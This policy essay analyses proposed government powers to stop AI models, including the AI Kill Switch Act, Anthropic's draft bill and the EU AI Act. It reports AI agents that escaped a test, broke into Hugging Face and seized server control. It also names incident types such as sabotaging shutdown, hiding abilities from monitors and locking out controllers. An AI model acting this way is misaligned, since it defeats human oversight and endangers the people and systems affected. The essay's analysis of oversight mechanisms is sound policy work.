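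Democratic governments have little incentive to prevent disasters, however. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential votes with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. A government that shuts down a dangerous AI model in time may therefore be blamed for the disruption and get no credit for preventing the disaster. This makes the critics' worry about lost trust more serious, but it also means a government could protect its popularity by acting too late.

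Crises can also raise trust, even when governments respond with coercion. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before the September 11 attacks to 90 percent about two weeks later. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries in March and April 2020. People who answered after their country's lockdown began reported more trust in government and more satisfaction with democracy than those who answered before. A Dutch study by Dominik Schraff found that rising infections explained the increase in trust better than the lockdown did, which suggests that people were frightened and looked to the government for protection.

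This is a serious problem for a simple version of the critics' argument, because a lockdown restricts people far more than withdrawing a chatbot does. But governments announced lockdowns publicly, explained why they thought them necessary and applied them to nearly everyone, whereas the June order was a private letter that singled out foreigners. Increases in trust during a crisis also tend to fade, and Bush's had largely disappeared by early 2004, so a government that needs AI companies' cooperation for decades can't rely on such increases.

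Polls suggest that the public would welcome stricter control of AI, at least in principle:

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 American adults, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80 percent chose this, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, fall 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64 percent said not until it is proved safe and controllable, or never |
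| Pew Research Center | 5,410 American adults, August 2024, published April 2025 | Is the bigger worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58 percent said not far enough, and 21 percent too far |
| Pew Research Center | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries, spring 2025 | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | In the United States, 44 percent did and 47 percent did not |

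The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its poll deserves some caution, but Gallup and Pew found similar attitudes. Officials who shut down a dangerous model could reasonably claim that most Americans want their government to put safety ahead of speed.

They could not claim that most Americans trust them to do it. Many people evidently want strict rules but doubt that the government will apply them well. The poll questions also concern rules and regulation, which suggest published standards rather than secret orders, forced access or seizure. The polls predate the June order and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which might have changed people's minds. Foreign trust was already low. In the median country Pew surveyed, 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent who trusted the EU.

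Public support is also different from the cooperation that critics worry about losing. Even if 80 percent of Americans approved of seizing a laboratory, the few hundred engineers who could help officials find a missing checkpoint might be among the other 20 percent.

Defenders of emergency powers can also question whether later consequences matter as much as critics assume. They can argue that a government should worry about its reputation for fairness if it will deal with AI companies every month for 30 years, but not if it faces a system about to escape human control for good, because if it fails it may have no future dealings with those companies. This reply is correct if officials know which situation they are in, but they seem to have misjudged it in June 2026. If they often make mistakes like that, they will lose trust over false alarms and have less of it in a real emergency.

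Finally, refusing limited powers now may lead to harsher ones after a disaster. In early 2020 Taiwan screened travelers and tracked the phones of people in quarantine, and it had no national lockdown that year. Many countries that had hesitated to impose smaller restrictions confined nearly everyone to their homes. Taiwan is an island with recent experience of an epidemic, so its success does not prove that early intrusion always prevents greater intrusion. But the same pattern is plausible for AI. A legislature that refuses to let inspectors into a dozen companies this year might, after a catastrophe, vote to put monitoring software on every home computer.

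Critics can accept this and still object to how the June order worked. Taiwan's government held daily press briefings and acted under a communicable disease law that its legislature had revised after the SARS epidemic of 2003. It moved quickly because it had settled much of the procedure years earlier.

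## Limits that could make a shutdown power acceptable

A legislature could set the procedure for shutting down an AI model before anyone needs it, as Taiwan did for epidemics. The June 2026 order persuaded even some opponents of heavy regulation that Congress should try to do this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the episode strengthened the case for a federal framework on AI. A shutdown law would have to answer at least eight questions, and a good answer to each would meet an objection to the power.

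| Question | Objection that a good answer would meet |
|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | Companies cannot tell what will get a model shut down |
| Who decides? | One official can use the power against a critic |
| On what evidence? | Most alarms may be false |
| For how long? | Emergency powers outlast emergencies |
| Who reviews the order? | A company can lose its business before a judge hears the case |
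| Who gets compensation? | Innocent people pay for officials' mistakes |
| What must officials publish? | Nobody outside the government can check its reasons |
| How does service resume? | A temporary stop becomes a permanent ban through neglect |

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

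The bill covers an AI system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below California's threshold of 10^26.

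As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a threshold set in dollars stops covering some training runs that it once covered. Meanwhile, better training methods make runs of that size more capable. To address this, the bill has the secretary update the definitions every year.

The revenue test is harder to defend. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a very capable model but sold nothing would be exempt, even though stopping that model would inconvenience few people. A company that only published its weights might also be exempt, because the bill refers to hosted services, programming interfaces and similar mechanisms.

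Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says no current law guarantees that they can. This is a modest demand for a model on a company's own servers. In June, Anthropic cut off every user of two models within about five hours of receiving the government's letter.

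Suspending accounts affects individuals most directly. The company would have to be able to cut off any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of causing a serious incident, breaking the law, or violating the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such a suspension, but only the company could petition against it. A journalist who lost access would need another legal route, such as a constitutional claim. Congress could let affected users petition too and remove terms-of-service violations as a ground for suspension, with almost no loss of safety.

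### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
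- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A published list partly answers the complaint that companies cannot predict when the government will act. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer made this complaint after the June order, writing that the government should not "hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". But the list's loss-of-control item sets no minimum level of harm, so a chatbot that kept returning to one political topic, like the one in Perez's data, might qualify. The bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but companies would still have little idea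 which malfunctions might bring an order.

The trigger is also too narrow in one respect, because the incident must already have happened. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards but nobody had yet used it to do harm, the secretary would probably have to wait. So the bill probably would not have authorized the June order against Anthropic.

The bill would not have prevented that order either. Nothing in it makes it the only way to stop a model, so an administration that found its conditions inconvenient could go back to export controls. Congress addressed a similar problem in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which declares certain statutes to be the exclusive means of wiretapping for intelligence purposes. Without such a clause, a shutdown law would give the government a new power while leaving its existing ones as unpredictable as before.

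### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not apply to that attack, because the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, while the break-in began inside a test and one of the models involved was unreleased.

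A government lawyer could contest both points. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents on the public internet had left theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI said the attack occurred during an internal evaluation. On the unreleased model, the lawyer could argue that OpenAI earns far more than $500 million from its other models and that, as Roll Call reports, one of its GPT models also took part. A court might accept these arguments, but a law written in response to an attack should clearly cover a repeat of it.

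Cybersecurity analyst Luke O'Grady, a critic of the bill, also objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (2026) that the testing exemption excludes the scenarios that prompted lawmakers to act. But some exemption is necessary. Testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. Congress could exempt only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

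Even with that change, the secretary could have done little before July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The bill would then have given OpenAI 15 days to report, until August 4. Companies should have to report an escape onto the internet within hours.

The fines for failing to report an escape might also be too low. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report one, hiding it was cheaper unless the fine exceeded $1.5 billion. At the bill's maximum of $2 million a day for ordinary violations, a fine would take 750 days to reach that amount. At the maximum of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, it would take 75 days.

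Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Unlike Lieu's bill, Anthropic's draft would allow the government to act before an incident, but only if the potential harm were much greater than the level Lieu's bill sets.

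The EU's AI Act takes another approach. It lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The three laws would treat the cases of the runaway agents, the bypassed model and the dangerous training run very differently:

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a company's test | Disputed | Only if they imminently threaten harm above the threshold | Probably not, if the model is not on the market |
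| Someone bypasses a public model's safeguards | Probably not until serious harm results | Only if the bypass imminently threatens harm above the threshold | Yes |
| A training run may produce a dangerous model in a year | No | No | Probably not |

None of them would clearly let officials stop the training run, which supports the earlier argument that a legislature should deal with training runs through ordinary rules.

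### When most alarms are false

A power to shut down AI models before they cause harm depends on officials' ability to recognize dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 49.9 safe ones, so only about 3.5 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous.

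If the regulator suspended every flagged model for a week, and each suspension cost $100 million, the false alarms would cost about $5 billion. Companies and the public would also learn that alarms are nearly always wrong, which would make the next one easier to ignore.

Retesting the flagged models helps a lot. This table shows the effect if each new test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of those in earlier tests.

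| Tests failed | Dangerous models still flagged | Safe models still flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

If the regulator keeps testing until the answer is clear, it will have mistakenly cleared 27 percent of the dangerous models by the third test. The mistakes also may not be independent, since a model that can hide an ability from one test may be able to hide it from all three.

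The numbers support graduated measures, which do little harm when the evidence is weak. After one failed test, a regulator could have the company slow the model down or disable one ability while testing continues. After two, it could limit the model to known customers, and after three, suspend it. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider a similar scale that includes throttling, disabling a capability, reverting to an earlier version, suspension and shutdown.

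A graduated response might have worked in June 2026. Fable already diverted cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to do the same with all coding requests for a few days. That would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable available to everyone else.

Sometimes the regulator should not wait for a second test. Suppose that test takes a week and will settle the question. Let p be the chance that the flagged model is dangerous, h the chance that a dangerous model causes the disaster within that week, L the loss from the disaster, and C the cost of suspending a safe model for a week. If a suspension would prevent the disaster, the regulator should suspend first and test afterward when

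p · h · L > (1 − p) · C

With p at 3.5 percent, h at 1 percent and C at $100 million, an immediate suspension makes sense only if the disaster would cost more than about $276 billion. A regulator should therefore test before suspending when the worst plausible outcome is a $1 billion theft, but suspend first when it is a pandemic. If the harm has already begun, h is close to 1 and the threshold drops to about $2.8 billion. A cheaper measure also lowers the threshold. If throttling cost $5 million a week and worked as well as suspension, it would be worthwhile against any disaster costing more than about $14 billion.

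These results depend heavily on the assumption that only 2 models in 1,000 are dangerous. If 100 were, the same test would produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. Evidence about a particular model can likewise raise the odds that it is dangerous. Logs that show agents breaking into another company's servers are far more convincing than a failed screening test, which is a good reason for Lieu's bill to require an incident. But this requirement means officials have to wait until something has gone wrong.

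### Who decides, and who can overrule the decision

The Commerce Department issued the June order without interagency review. Lieu's bill would require the secretary of homeland security to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Consultation might catch an obvious mistake, but all three officials serve the president, and the secretary of homeland security could ignore the other two. O'Grady thinks the bill gives CISA far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk.

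A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. On that timetable, Anthropic could have petitioned by Sunday, June 14, and would have had a decision by June 19, eleven days before the government lifted the order. But the secretary might have refused by staying silent, and Anthropic would not have learned the government's reasons. Congress could improve the bill with a small change, either ending the order if the secretary doesn't answer in time or at least requiring a written explanation.

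The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, provided it did so within 60 days of the order's issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court, which took 200 days to reach its main ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Courts can suspend an order while they consider it, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do so for Anthropic. A company might therefore lose its customers long before it won its case.

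Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court to block a model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The department would have to make a detailed case for blocking the model, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

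This is a strong answer to the fear that an official will punish a critic. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Judges normally weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction. Hashim also argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

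Going to court before a shutdown need not be slow. Under the federal courts' ordinary rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. Surveillance law lets the government act even faster in an emergency. The attorney general can approve a foreign intelligence wiretap without a court order but must apply to a judge within seven days.

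A shutdown law could follow the wiretap rule by letting an official order an immediate stop that would lapse after seven days unless a judge approved it. This resembles the week of unilateral action that Ackerman would allow the executive, but with approval coming from a judge instead of the legislature. Under such a law, officials could act against runaway agents in minutes, and a company targeted out of spite would lose a week of business instead of months.

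The judge would need help assessing the evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft also relies on evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warns that such auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". A judge would have more reason to trust an evaluator licensed and assigned by the government than one chosen by the company.

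### How an order should end

Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for an emergency order. A company that lost its petition and its court case could remain shut down indefinitely, even if it had fixed the problem. Perez proposes that an order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The order would also specify the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the company has met them.

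An automatic expiry date can end a shutdown too early. The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, until November 2020. If the order had lapsed after 30 days, airlines could have flown the aircraft before Boeing had replaced its faulty software. Allowing renewal on fresh evidence avoids this, provided that someone other than the issuing official must approve it. Under the National Emergencies Act, presidents can renew the emergencies they declare, and some have lasted for decades.

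The conditions for restarting a model matter as much as the date. Perez notes that no law required the testing and staged return that ended the June suspension. A statute could require the same steps and give the testers a deadline, so that a staff shortage at an agency did not keep a model offline. If the testers missed the deadline for a model that had escaped its developer's control, a judge should decide whether to restart it, because an automatic restart could be disastrous.

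Stopping a model can also cause harm, because a hospital may rely on it to sort patients or a utility to manage its network. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and Lieu's bill requires the secretary to consider the same risk. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. This would protect patients during an ordinary outage as well as a government-ordered shutdown.

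The bill also provides no compensation, so a company or customer harmed by a false alarm would have to rely on the uncertain protection of the Takings Clause. Federal courts normally require a private party that obtains a restraining order to post security, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, but they exempt the federal government. Congress could guarantee compensation. Paying it from the agency's own budget would give officials a reason to prefer cheaper measures to shutdowns, but it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. A separate fund that published every payment would be safer.

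The bill does better than the June letter on publicity. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, and the secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions ordered. But the bill sets no deadline for that report and does not require anyone to publish it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws.

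Security researchers customarily limit secrecy about a flaw by giving the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish the details. A shutdown law could require officials to publish the order and a summary of their reasons within a few days, and the technical evidence once the company had repaired the problem or a set period had passed.

### Stopping powers in other countries

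These are the seven instruments in Perez's survey of forty that have binding provisions on stopping:

| Law | What triggers a stop | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central agency can demand an emergency shutdown, which the recipient can refuse for good cause |
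| Korea's Framework Act on AI | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The science minister can order the company to end the violation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A serious incident | State agencies can require suspension or recall, and developers must also act themselves |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A provider refuses to correct violations, or the circumstances are serious | Regulators can suspend the service |
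| China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections | The provider must limit or stop the service, and regulators can order it stopped |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee changes a model so that it can no longer label its output | The provider must revoke the license within 96 hours |

The ratio of seven to forty makes the gap look slightly wider than it is, because the forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same narrow problem. Only the European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a running system, and only the European law has a binding provision on general-purpose models. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or power supply that a system depends on.

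The EU law also separates legal authority from technical control. It requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but no public authority can press it. A company using such a system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system is dangerous, but it relies largely on the developer for the information to judge that. If the developer of a general-purpose model ignores the Commission's demands, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office to a risk, but it has no power of its own to access a model.

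Korea's emergency shutdown power has a clear trigger, an imminent threat to life, which does not depend on the company's judgment. But any agency head can invoke the power, so nobody in particular has to prepare to use it. Perez doubts that it could work in a real emergency.

China's rules involve more planning. The 2026 measures call for an emergency response plan and require providers to keep records when they stop a service over a security threat and to notify users before a service ends. But Perez finds that the stopping provisions in China's rules serve to control information. The 2023 rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, and regulators can suspend a provider that refuses to make corrections. A government could use such a power as easily against a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects as against a dangerous model.

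Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, but its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is a useful comparison on time limits and review. Emergency regulations under the act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that violate human rights. The act is less protective on compensation, because it allows ministers to confiscate property with or without paying for it.

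### Whether a kill switch is a security weakness

O'Grady argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a deliberate vulnerability that attackers will try to exploit. His main example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. O'Grady fears that as AI agents take on work in banking, power grids and water systems, an attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could shut down much of the economy.

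O'Grady accepts that the analogy has limits, since the Clipper Chip threatened the privacy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Another difference is that the flaw the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users forge the data field that gave the government access, so they could use the encryption while shutting the government out. It did not let strangers read people's calls. The closest parallel to this flaw for AI is a switch that fails when officials need it, perhaps because the model has learned to disable it.

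Supporters of the bill can also reply that the switch mostly exists already. Anyone who runs a service on central servers can turn it off, and so could an attacker who gained administrator access. The bill leaves the controls with the company, which would carry out the government's orders. That is much safer than a channel that would let officials, or someone impersonating them, shut down a model directly.

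Impersonation would still be a risk, because an attacker who could send a convincing shutdown order might not need to break into anything. Perez therefore recommends that companies use systems the AI cannot reach to verify who sent a command and whether that person has authority to give it. Companies should also test their backups, because a genuine order could cause the same disruption as a forged one.

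OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of one of the company's internal servers earlier in the same month that the Washington Examiner published *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The article describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers, and dismisses the scenario as science fiction that makes for bad policy, but the OpenAI incident makes it less far-fetched than it sounds. If an AI system can lock out its controllers, they need a way to stop it that does not run through its own servers, such as cutting the power, which the bill does not require.

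O'Grady's objection is strongest against switches built into the hardware. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorization. These chips could help against a model that had locked everyone else out, but whoever stole or withheld the renewal key could disable thousands of harmless machines. Lieu's bill does not call for such chips.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

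None of these American proposals had become law by early December. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which convenes on January 3. Its prospects in the House should be better then, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus.

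The FRONTIER Act was also pending. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

Nobody had introduced Anthropic's draft bill. The company promised to revise it after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the text translated the company's existing proposals and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

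*Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu also planned to release a separate bill on AI testing and disclosure before the end of the year. He wants Congress to set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, because specific requirements may need revising as the technology changes. That approach makes sense for defining a frontier model, but much less for setting expiry dates, court review and compensation, since an agency has little reason to write strict limits on its own power.
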